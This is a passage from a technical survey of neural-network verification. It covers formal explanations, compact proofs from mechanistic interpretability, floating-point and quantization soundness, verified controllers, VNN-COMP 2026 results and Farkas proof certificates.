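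FAME was also tested on a larger network that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, where the exact method ran out of time or memory. It freed an average of 476 pixels in about 32 minutes per image. Keeping the remaining 548 pixels fixed guarantees the decision, but a person who sees more than half of an image highlighted learns little about why the network chose its label.

De Palma and colleagues instead speed up the original procedure. Consecutive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so their tool, FaVeX, reuses the search tree from the previous query and looks for new counterexamples close to the previous near-miss. On small networks, this made it up to 16 times as fast as the VeriX+ strategy, with explanations of the same size.

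The largest network tested has 230,000 ReLUs. With the standard definition of an explanation, explaining each handwritten digit took about four hours, and 452 of its 784 pixels stayed in the explanation. The verifier found no counterexamples. All 452 pixels stayed because queries timed out, so the result did not show that any of them mattered.

FaVeX can also keep the undecided pixels free in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On average over only three images, this took 74 minutes per image and gave an explanation of about 457 pixels, with counterexamples for 207 of them. The counterexamples are weaker evidence than in the original procedure, because they may depend on changes to the undecided pixels as well as to the pixel being tested.

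A smaller explanation is possible if the user cares about one particular mistake. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* gives the example of a stop sign. The network may be closest to confusing it with a "no passing" sign, but confusing it with a 60 km/h sign would be much more dangerous. The method ranks the pixels by their influence on the choice between "stop" and "60". It then searches for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by ε without "60" scoring higher than "stop". This "even if" explanation lists pixels that may change, whereas an abductive explanation lists pixels that must stay the same. The guarantee applies only while the other pixels stay fixed.

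### The complexity of finding explanations

Checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient amounts to a single verification query, so it is as hard as verification. With a complete verifier, a tool can find a minimal set using at most one query per input.

Finding a minimum explanation appears to be harder still. It requires deciding whether there *exists* a set of at most k inputs that, when held fixed, gives the same decision for *all* values of the other inputs. Problems of this form belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that, for multilayer networks with yes/no inputs, this problem is among the hardest in the class. It can be solved quickly for a single unit, but it is NP-complete for one common type of decision diagram, so compiling a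 network into such a diagram does not make its smallest explanations easy to find.

These are worst-case results, but they help explain why practical tools stop at minimal sets. Even if a tool could answer every verification query instantly, it would still have to search among the possible sets of pixels, and a 784-pixel digit image has 2^784 of them.

### Can understanding shorten a proof?

Abductive explanations do not describe the steps between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those steps by reverse-engineering the algorithm that a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of understanding makes a network easier to verify.

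The researchers chose a task with a complete specification, in which a small transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each model has a single attention layer and none of the ReLU layers that transformers usually contain.

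The models use a simple method. Attention assigns a weight to each of the four numbers, and the weight increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. If the input is 5, 20, 31 and 12, then 31 gets roughly 800,000 times as much weight as 20. The model then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues turned this account into proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a given percentage. Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem shows that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The calculation runs that program on one model's weights. It makes up nearly all of the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations in it is a measure of the proof's length.

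The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. A shorter proof, called cubic, uses the structure of the attention layer. It shows that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, which greatly reduces the number of cases to check. "Subcubic" proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number. They assume the worst case for the small numbers as a group instead of checking each one separately.

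The team tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% | about 16,000 |
| Subcubic | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| Subcubic, without joint bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The last column measures how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure used in the proof is correct. For the first proof, this is 64 output scores for every possible input. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, which supports the idea that understanding can replace computation. The cubic proof is about one four-millionth the length of the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

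The subcubic proofs lose much more because the explanation leaves out part of the model. A single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention, accounts for nearly all of the 64 × 64 table of attention scores. The rest of the table is not zero, so a proof that uses only this pattern has to assume the worst case for the rest. Among models with proofs of the same length, those whose tables were closer to the pattern generally got higher bounds.

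These worst-case assumptions can build up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices that the model multiplies to produce the table. Each simplification caused a small error, but they could not rule out that the errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. Interval arithmetic was too loose on the small network for the same reason. Linear bounds helped there, but Gross and colleagues suspect that, for the leftover parts of a trained model, there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors do not build up.

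The last two rows of the table show that a better way of combining bounds doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation. When two quantities depend on the same input, the improved proof moves the average effect of that input from one to the other before taking the worst case of each.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, and cites two later papers that use the approach. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true performance with little computation. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves out something important will give a poor bound, but a poor bound does not prove that an explanation is wrong. The account of how the models find the largest number seems to be right, yet some proofs based on it guarantee an accuracy of only about a third.

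### Explaining large models

Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic aimed to fully understand how its models work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team has moved toward work that can help safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

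Besides difficulty, Lindsey attributes the change to an immediate need to investigate misbehaviour and to newer models solving more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable. Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the evidence when they came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, a belief based partly on a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret,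 but 99 to 100% were when the architecture was improved and the size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis.

Even if Cammarata is right, understandable neurons would not guarantee short proofs. Gross and colleagues understood the main mechanism of a one-layer model and still could not find a short argument that its small leftover effects were harmless. A large language model has many more layers in which such effects can build up, and there is usually no complete specification to verify it against.

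### Does a certifier need an explanation?

One view is that proofs are enough, because a proved property holds whether or not anyone understands the network, and an explanation cannot make it more certain. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues follows this logic, since it does not require anyone to explain how the AI works. Explanations can also create false confidence. For example, someone who saw the formula 2x1 − 1 might wrongly conclude that x2 did not matter.

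The opposing view is that people responsible for safety need reasons as well as guarantees. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* argues that users in safety-critical fields need explanations that are understandable and formally guaranteed. De Palma and colleagues say that users and auditors must understand why a model made a prediction and whether small changes to the input would alter it. Regulators also ask for more than a list of proved properties in their explainability objectives, which a later section covers.

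The specification problem is the best argument for the second view. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors, and the designers wanted the alarm to go off only when both readings support it. Proving the property y ≤ 1.2 would not reveal that the network fails to do this. The abductive explanation at (0.9, 0.5) would, because it shows that x1 alone sets off the alarm. The engineers could then add the missing requirement and test it with a verifier. Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact maps exposed faults in an ACAS Xu network in a similar way.

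If the specification were complete, a certifier would not need an explanation to know that the network meets it. In practice, explanations help find requirements that nobody thought to write down. This matters most for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, where proved properties cover only a small part of what people want. But formal explanations are weakest for these tasks, since they can take more than an hour per image to compute and still include over half of the pixels.

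## Does a proof about the mathematical network hold for the running program?

Most of the proofs described so far are about a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation. The resulting error in the output is normally too small to matter, but it can break a property that holds only by a tiny margin, and someone who controls the weights can make the error large.

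### Rounding and the order of operations

Single-precision (32-bit) floating point stores 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but 2^24 + 1 needs a 25th digit. That number lies halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2^24. A program that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision therefore gets 0. In double precision, which stores 53 digits, it gets 1. It also gets 1 in single precision if it subtracts 2^24 from 2^24 before adding the 1.

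Rounding can also change the shape of a function. SoftSign, an activation function with the formula x/(1 + |x|), always increases over the real numbers. Manino and colleagues give two 32-bit inputs for which the computed function decreases:

| Input | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

The error comes from rounding in the denominator. Single-precision numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a sum halfway between two adjacent single-precision numbers, and the tie rule rounds it up. The denominator is then slightly too large, which makes the quotient too small.

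In the small network, both ReLUs are active or exactly zero whenever x1 = 1, so y = 2x1 − 1 = 1 whatever x2 is. The property "if x1 = 1, then y is at least 1" holds over the real numbers, but whether it holds for a single-precision program depends on the order of operations in a. Suppose x2 = 2^−24, about 0.00000006. A program that adds x1 and x2 first rounds the sum to 1 and gets a = 0. Its output is then b = 1 − 2^−24, which violates the property. A program that subtracts 1 from x1 first outputs exactly 1.

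There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and one unit of a network may add hundreds. Because ONNX does not specify the order of addition, the same file can give different outputs on different platforms.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

For a verifier that computes bounds, theoretical soundness in the sense of Szász and colleagues means that the bounds contain the output of exact arithmetic. Practical soundness means that they contain every output the deployed program could give. That output can depend on the processor, the software library and even the run, because some parallel programs do not always add numbers in the same order.

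Even theoretical soundness requires care, because the verifier's own calculations involve rounding. The usual remedy is directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, reports that few verifiers do this. PyRAT does so on ordinary processors, but its version for graphics processors cannot, because it relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that does not let a program choose the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot's tool, JET, uses directed rounding on a graphics processor. In their preliminary experiments, several leading verifiers produced false conclusions because they did not account for rounding.

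Directed rounding does not make a verifier practically sound. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) illustrate this with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision:

| Order of addition | Program's result | Interval with directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

The exact sum is 2^53 + 2, and both intervals contain it, so both are theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the two small numbers first and the deployed program starts with 2^53, the program outputs 2^53, which lies outside the verifier's interval. The verifier's own arithmetic is correct, but its interval covers only one order of addition.

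Szász and colleagues got every verifier they tested to accept networks that were unsafe when deployed. The Continental slides introduce two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, whose bounds are meant to cover changes in the order of operations.

### How often rounding changes the answer

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. They searched for these inputs deliberately, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user would receive a false proof.

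*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides more direct evidence by examining a formally verified robustness tool that calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no error. The tool's proofs still assume that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray tested them on three image classifiers that run in single precision.

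A search over all single-precision inputs found false proofs for every classifier, but only for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. Murray then used the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, and searched for ordinary digital images that would refute the proofs for test images, but found none.

The result was different when Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as the original, at 98.33% instead of 98.40%. The tool still declared 9,549 of 10,000 test images robust, but at least 24 of these declarations were false. For the altered classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the declarations were false. The tool could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

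Manino and colleagues found the opposite error when they translated competition problems into C programs. Verifiers had reported counterexamples for 208 properties, but for two of these properties, none of the reported counterexamples worked in the C program.

Rounding therefore seems unlikely to make a robustness result fail for the running program if a trusted team trained the network in the ordinary way. The risk is greater if the network comes from someone else, or if the property holds by only a small margin. In either case, a certifier needs separate evidence about the size of the rounding error, because a proof over the real numbers does not account for it.

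### How the competition judges counterexamples

Rounding makes counterexamples harder to check as well. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem the tools had to solve. For example, the small network never outputs more than 1 on the square. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1.00005, 0) would count as a counterexample, because it is only 0.00005 outside the square and gives y = 1.0001. Under those rules, one tool could correctly prove the property while another correctly refuted it.

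The 2026 competition used a stricter procedure:

1. The input must satisfy the specification exactly.
2. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX files.
3. If the resulting output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
4. If the output misses a violation by at most 10^−4, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

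This prevents a tool from refuting a true property with a counterexample slightly outside the input region. But two contradictory answers can still both earn full points if the output falls within the tolerance.

The rule could also penalize a correct proof. A verifier could prove over the real numbers that the small network outputs at least 1 whenever x1 = 1. If ONNX Runtime added x1 and x2 first, the input (1, 2^−24) would count as a counterexample, and the verifier would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is rounded, so verdicts very close to a boundary depend on the implementation. Using the same software version makes those verdicts repeatable, but they may still not apply to another computer.

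### Verifying the program directly

One way to avoid the mismatch is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function. Automated software verifiers can analyze C programs, including their floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property that is known to hold or fail. It holds for 450 programs ("safe") and fails for 462 ("unsafe").

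With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave a correct answer in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%. In the rest, they ran out of time or memory, or gave up. The four with the most correct answers were:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
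| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |

Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but do not lead to a faulty program being certified. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it reported false properties as proved.

Network size was a major obstacle. On average, the software verifiers solved 42% of the problems about a single layer, but fewer than 10% of those about small networks made for the benchmark. On two sets of networks taken from VNN-COMP, the averages were 3% and 0%. Neural-network verifiers can handle much larger networks because they reason about a few linear pieces, while a software verifier that models every bit has to account for the rounding of every multiplication and addition.

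Mathematical functions cause another difficulty, because many activation functions use exponentials and the C language does not fix exactly how a computer rounds them. Manino and colleagues therefore ran an extra experiment and gave the verifiers the source code of a specific mathematical library. This removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs but did not help them solve many more problems.

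These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools, and later versions show no steady improvement. ESBMC solved 231 problems in 2025 but gave ten wrong answers. In 2026 it gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 problems. Verifying the program directly would give the most relevant guarantee, but it is not yet practical for most networks.

### Proving a property with a margin

A more practical approach is to have a verifier prove a slightly stronger property of the real-number function than the program needs, and then show by a separate calculation that rounding errors are too small to make the program violate the required property.

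The small network's output is proved never to exceed 1, and the property allows up to 1.2, so the program's output can be off by up to 0.2 without violating the property. The program does four additions or subtractions. Whatever their order, the results all lie between −1 and 2, where single-precision rounding changes each result by at most 2^−24. The ReLUs do not enlarge these errors. The total error is therefore at most 4 × 2^−24, about 0.00000024, which is less than 1/800,000 of the allowed 0.2. The program never outputs more than 1.00000024.

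This argument covers every single-precision input in the square and every order of addition. It would not work for the property y ≤ 1, which leaves no margin. The program might still satisfy that property, but showing this would require a different proof.

In a larger network, the main source of error is the weighted sums. If a sum has n products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

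plus a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. In single precision, u is 2^−24, so for 784 inputs the first factor is about 0.00005. The bound holds for any order of addition. It uses absolute values because large positive and negative terms can cancel while their rounding errors remain. In 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, for example, the absolute values add up to about 34 million, although the result is only 1.

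Each later layer also transforms the errors it receives and adds its own. An analysis that uses the worst case at every step can therefore predict a much larger error than the program ever makes, and the margin has to cover that predicted error.

### Putting rounding into the constraints

A verifier can also include rounding errors in its encoding of the network. The exact encoding of the small network contains the equation a = x1 + x2 − 1. An encoding that allows for rounding would replace it with two inequalities:

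x1 + x2 − 1 − 2^−23 ≤ a ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 + 2^−23

The allowance of 2^−23 covers the two roundings needed to compute a. Similar allowances go into the other equations. If no solution violates the property, the program cannot violate it either. The encoding is now a relaxation of the program, because it also permits errors that the program never makes.

FMIPVerify, a tool based on mixed-integer programming, uses intervals of real numbers to account for floating-point errors. Its published tests used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. According to Murray, the networks were about a tenth the size of those in Murray's own study, so the approach has not yet been shown to work at a practical scale.

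### Lipschitz certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's method is much faster because it uses a Lipschitz constant instead of following individual ReLUs. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much an output can change for each unit of change in the input. The largest slope of the small network is 2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. At (0.875, 0.5) the output is 0.75, which is 0.25 above the alarm threshold, so the input would have to move a straight-line distance of at least 0.125 to reach the threshold.

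The rounded program does not have a useful Lipschitz constant. Two inputs that are almost identical can round to different results, so the output can jump by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and allows for rounding separately. The check has three steps:

1. Run the program on the input and record its margin over the closest alternative decision.
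2. Subtract the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the radius. This covers the change in the real-number function.
3. Subtract a bound on the program's rounding error at the original input, and another that holds for every input within the radius.

If the remainder is positive for every alternative decision, no permitted input can change the decision. In the small-network example, both rounding bounds are 0.00000024. Subtracting them reduces the proved radius from 0.125 to about 0.12499976. The method must also show that no intermediate result becomes too large for the number format, since the rounding-error formulas would not apply if one did.

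Murray's check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. The table gives the share of test inputs that it proved robust:

| Images | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Characters (EMNIST-ByClass) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
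| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs measures the single-precision error at the test input, up to the double-precision run's own error, which has a very small bound. The second run also gives tighter limits on the values inside the network, which reduces the error bound for nearby inputs.

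Allowing for rounding had little effect on three of these networks but a large effect on the photograph classifier. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, while the amount of change to be tolerated depends on the radius. The photographs have thousands of values and a small radius, so the predicted rounding error takes up more of the margin. Network size does not explain the difference, because the character classifier has the same hidden layers as the photograph classifier.

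How a tool adds up rounding errors also matters. Murray compared the method with ERAN, an older verifier that adds a rounding allowance to each multiplication in its analysis. On the photographs, the share of images that ERAN both classified correctly and proved robust fell from 41.26% to 3.00% once it allowed for single-precision rounding, even with a setting that underestimated the rounding error. With Murray's method, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%, although the method covered a larger region around each image.

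Neither tool proved anything in the 16-bit format, where rounding errors are about 8,000 times as large. This is a serious limit because low precision saves memory and energy. Murray's tool also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its theory does not cover hardware that combines or reorders operations in ways outside the standard rules. Even a proof with a margin depends on an accurate description of the target machine. The later section on aviation standards discusses how closely the deployed program must reproduce the described model.

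### Integer networks

Small computers often run quantized networks, which use integers of perhaps eight bits instead of floating-point numbers. Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order if no sum is too large for the format. For a unit with 784 inputs, the products of 8-bit numbers add up to at most about 26 million. A 32-bit integer can hold about 2.1 billion, so the sum cannot overflow.

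The network still has to round between layers. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) define a layer that computes a weighted sum of integers, divides it by a power of two and rounds down, then limits the result to a fixed range. If the sum is 187 and the divisor is 16, the layer rounds the quotient of about 11.7 down to 11. Because the definition fixes every step, all correct implementations give the same output.

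Quantization removes the dependence on order, but it also changes the function. Suppose the small network stores its inputs in steps of 0.25. The input (0.6, 0) becomes (0.5, 0), so y falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the alarm no longer goes off. A proof about the original network does not apply to the quantized one. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that some properties held or failed depending on the number of bits, including in networks used in practice.

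A verifier therefore has to analyze the quantized network itself or bound its difference from the original. Direct analysis is difficult because rounding down turns each ReLU's slope into a staircase. A ReLU has two linear pieces, but an 8-bit output can have 256 steps, and each extra bit doubles that number. Solving a separate linear program for each combination of steps quickly becomes impractical, so tools usually encode the bits as a logical formula and give it to an SMT solver.

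Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a formula about bits. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size, even if it needs exponential time. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Verifying real-number ReLU networks is NP-complete, so if they are right, verifying quantized networks against such formulas is harder.

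The proof starts from formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", such as "for every A there exists a B that makes this statement true". To represent such a formula, the network must record how B depends on A in a table whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables. The proof stores each table in a single unit with an enormous number of bits. This is possible because the problem's description gives only the number of bits, and even a huge number can be written briefly.

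Practical networks do not have units like that. If the number of bits is fixed at eight, a counterexample is short and can be checked quickly by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore does not fully explain why tools for 8-bit networks lag behind. Better encodings can help considerably. Henzinger and colleagues made SMT-based verification up to a thousand times faster by removing redundant bits and constraints.

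### Controllers with limited precision

In a control loop, small rounding errors could build up across steps. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the idea of a margin to this setting and proves safety for an unlimited number of steps.

Control can be described as a game in which a "Demon" chooses each action and tries to keep the system safe, while an "Angel" disturbs the sensor reading or the action by up to a fixed amount. A control rule is robust if the Demon always has an action that remains safe whatever the Angel does.

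Their simplest example is a robot facing a wall. It chooses a speed once per second and is safe if it cannot reach the wall before its next decision. If the robot can only move forwards or stop, this rule works in exact arithmetic but is not robust. When the robot is touching the wall, it must choose a speed of exactly zero, because any positive error causes a collision. Allowing the robot to reverse would solve this problem, but using more precise arithmetic would not.

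The method then has three stages:

1. Prove that the control rule is robust to errors up to a chosen limit.
2. Prove that the real-number controller stays safe with any error up to that limit.
3. Generate a program whose rounding error is below the limit.

Teuber and colleagues proved that a simple robot controller was safe with speed errors of up to 0.25. A program using 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a fixed position for the binary point, had an error of at most 0.00000537. Since this was far below the limit, they could reduce the precision to 17 bits or fewer and the proof would still hold. The program then took 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

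Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs and more than 12,000 parameters. An earlier proof had assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate, so its control rule was not robust to even a small braking error. They had to revise the rule before they could verify the network. Including the errors increased the verification time from about 2 minutes to 9.3 minutes, and generating the fixed-point program took about an hour and a half.

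Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as braking, coasting and accelerating. Rounding can change the choice for inputs close to a boundary between two actions, and no finite precision removes every such case. Teuber and colleagues therefore allow the program's choice to differ from the real-number network's for some inputs, but prove that wherever an error within the limit could change the choice, the resulting action is still safe.

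## How can a verifier's answer be checked?

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but there is usually no such test when a verifier reports that a property holds. Verifiers often have more than 20,000 lines of code, and bugs in programs of that size are inevitable, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025; DNN stands for deep neural network). Without further evidence, anyone who accepts the answer "proved" is trusting all of that code.

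### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organizers penalized eight of the thirteen tools for incorrect or unsupported answers:

| Tool | Penalized answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all in SAT ReLU |
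| ACT | 10 | 7 in a benchmark with distorted digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | both in an image-generation benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

In these penalties, Ladner and colleagues count false proofs as well as cases in which a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames part of its poor performance on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Agate got no credit for any counterexample in the track, so this bug probably explains most of its 955 penalties. An invalid counterexample wastes time but does not make an unsafe network look safe.

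The table also leaves out any false proofs that nobody refuted. Under the competition's rules, "proved" counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs this way, although it does not prove properties. It runs the network on many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

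A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so such a guess raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance that nobody will refute it is above 93.75%.

### Problems with known answers

Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can catch false proofs. The SAT ReLU benchmark, for example, converts 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables into networks. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 problems correctly. They found a counterexample wherever one existed, which would have exposed any false proof by another tool.

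SoundnessBench uses networks that look safe but contain hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team designed it and made many of the counterexamples hard to find by projected gradient descent, the standard search method, which repeatedly adjusts the input to bring the output closer to a violation. SuperSimple relies on this method and found none of the counterexamples. PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. α,β-CROWN would have placed first on this benchmark without the one penalty it received.

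In the 2026 scoring, a false proof on SoundnessBench was penalized only if some tool found the hidden counterexample. The organizers plan to explore using the known answers directly to score results instead.

A verifier can also test itself as it runs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds, though it still received ten penalties. If a tool computed an upper bound of 0.5 for ReLU(a) in the small network on the square, testing the input (1, 1) would expose the error, because ReLU(a) is 1 there.

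All of these checks are tests, so they have the same weakness as testing a network. A verifier that passes them may still give a wrong answer to another question.

### Farkas certificates

Each answer can be checked separately if it comes with a proof certificate. A checker, which is a simpler program than the verifier, goes through the certificate. If the checker is sound, it will reject a false proof no matter how many bugs the verifier has.

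For linear constraints, the record can be very short. Write each constraint as a linear expression that must be at least zero. Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, states that the constraints have no solution exactly when there is a way to

1. multiply each one by a number that is zero or positive,
2. add up the results, and
3. end up with no variables and a negative constant.

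Such multipliers rule out a solution because a solution would make every expression at least zero, so their sum could not be negative. The lemma also guarantees that the multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, which is harder to prove.

Consider the case from branch and bound in which both ReLUs of the small network are active. There y = 2x1 − 1, and a violation of y ≤ 1.2 would require

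2x1 − 1 − 1.2 ≥ 0

The input region also requires 1 − x1 ≥ 0. Multiplying this by 2 and adding it to the first inequality gives

(2x1 − 2.2) + 2(1 − x1) = −0.2 ≥ 0

which is impossible. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. Finding them may take a verifier a long search, but checking them takes one line of arithmetic.

Gokavarapu's procedure checks that no multiplier is negative, that every variable cancels, and that the remaining constant has the wrong sign. Gokavarapu also proves that a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The example has one variable and needs two nonzero multipliers.

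### One certificate for the whole tree

A full proof needs a contradiction for every case. The branch-and-bound tree for the small network had three leaves, and each gets its own multipliers:

| Leaf | A violation requires | Add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | y − 1.2 ≥ 0 | 1 − y ≥ 0 | −0.2 ≥ 0 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 − 2.2 ≥ 0 | (1 − x1) + (1 − x2) ≥ 0 | −0.2 ≥ 0 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 2x1 − 2.2 ≥ 0 | 2(1 − x1) ≥ 0 | −0.2 ≥ 0 |

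The certificate is the tree together with these multipliers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, describe how a checker goes through it:

1. Confirm that the constraints at the root match the original query.
2. At each split, confirm that the two branches are the active and inactive states of a ReLU in the network, and update the constraints for each branch.
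3. At each leaf, combine the constraints as instructed and confirm that the result is impossible.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each ends in a contradiction. It can ignore why the verifier split a before b and how the verifier found the multipliers.

In the first leaf, y equals ReLU(b), and 1 − y ≥ 0 because b is at most 1. Proving this takes an extra step, since it depends on a fact about ReLUs and does not follow from the linear constraints alone. Certificates record such steps as lemmas. Each lemma names the rule used and includes a proof of the bounds it relies on. The checker accepts only rules from a list agreed in advance.

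### Why the checker uses fractions

The variables in a Farkas certificate have to cancel exactly, which floating-point arithmetic cannot guarantee. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A checker that requires exactly 0 would then reject a correct certificate. A checker that ignores small remainders might accept a false one, because a tiny leftover coefficient matters if its variable can be large.

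Exact fractions avoid both problems. Every weight stored as a floating-point number is exactly equal to a fraction, so converting the network introduces no error. Checking then needs only additions, multiplications and comparisons, all of which are exact. Exact arithmetic is slower, because the numerators and denominators can become very long. An exact check also proves the property only for the network computed with real numbers, so rounding in the deployed program still needs separate treatment.

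### Marabou's proofs

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, which they believed made it the first neural-network verifier to support its "proved" answers with certificates. Memory was a practical difficulty because Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times during a search. Most of these steps may play no part in the final contradiction, so the tool stores only one explanation for each variable's current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. When a bound improves, Marabou replaces the old explanation with one that derives the new bound directly from the starting constraints of that case.

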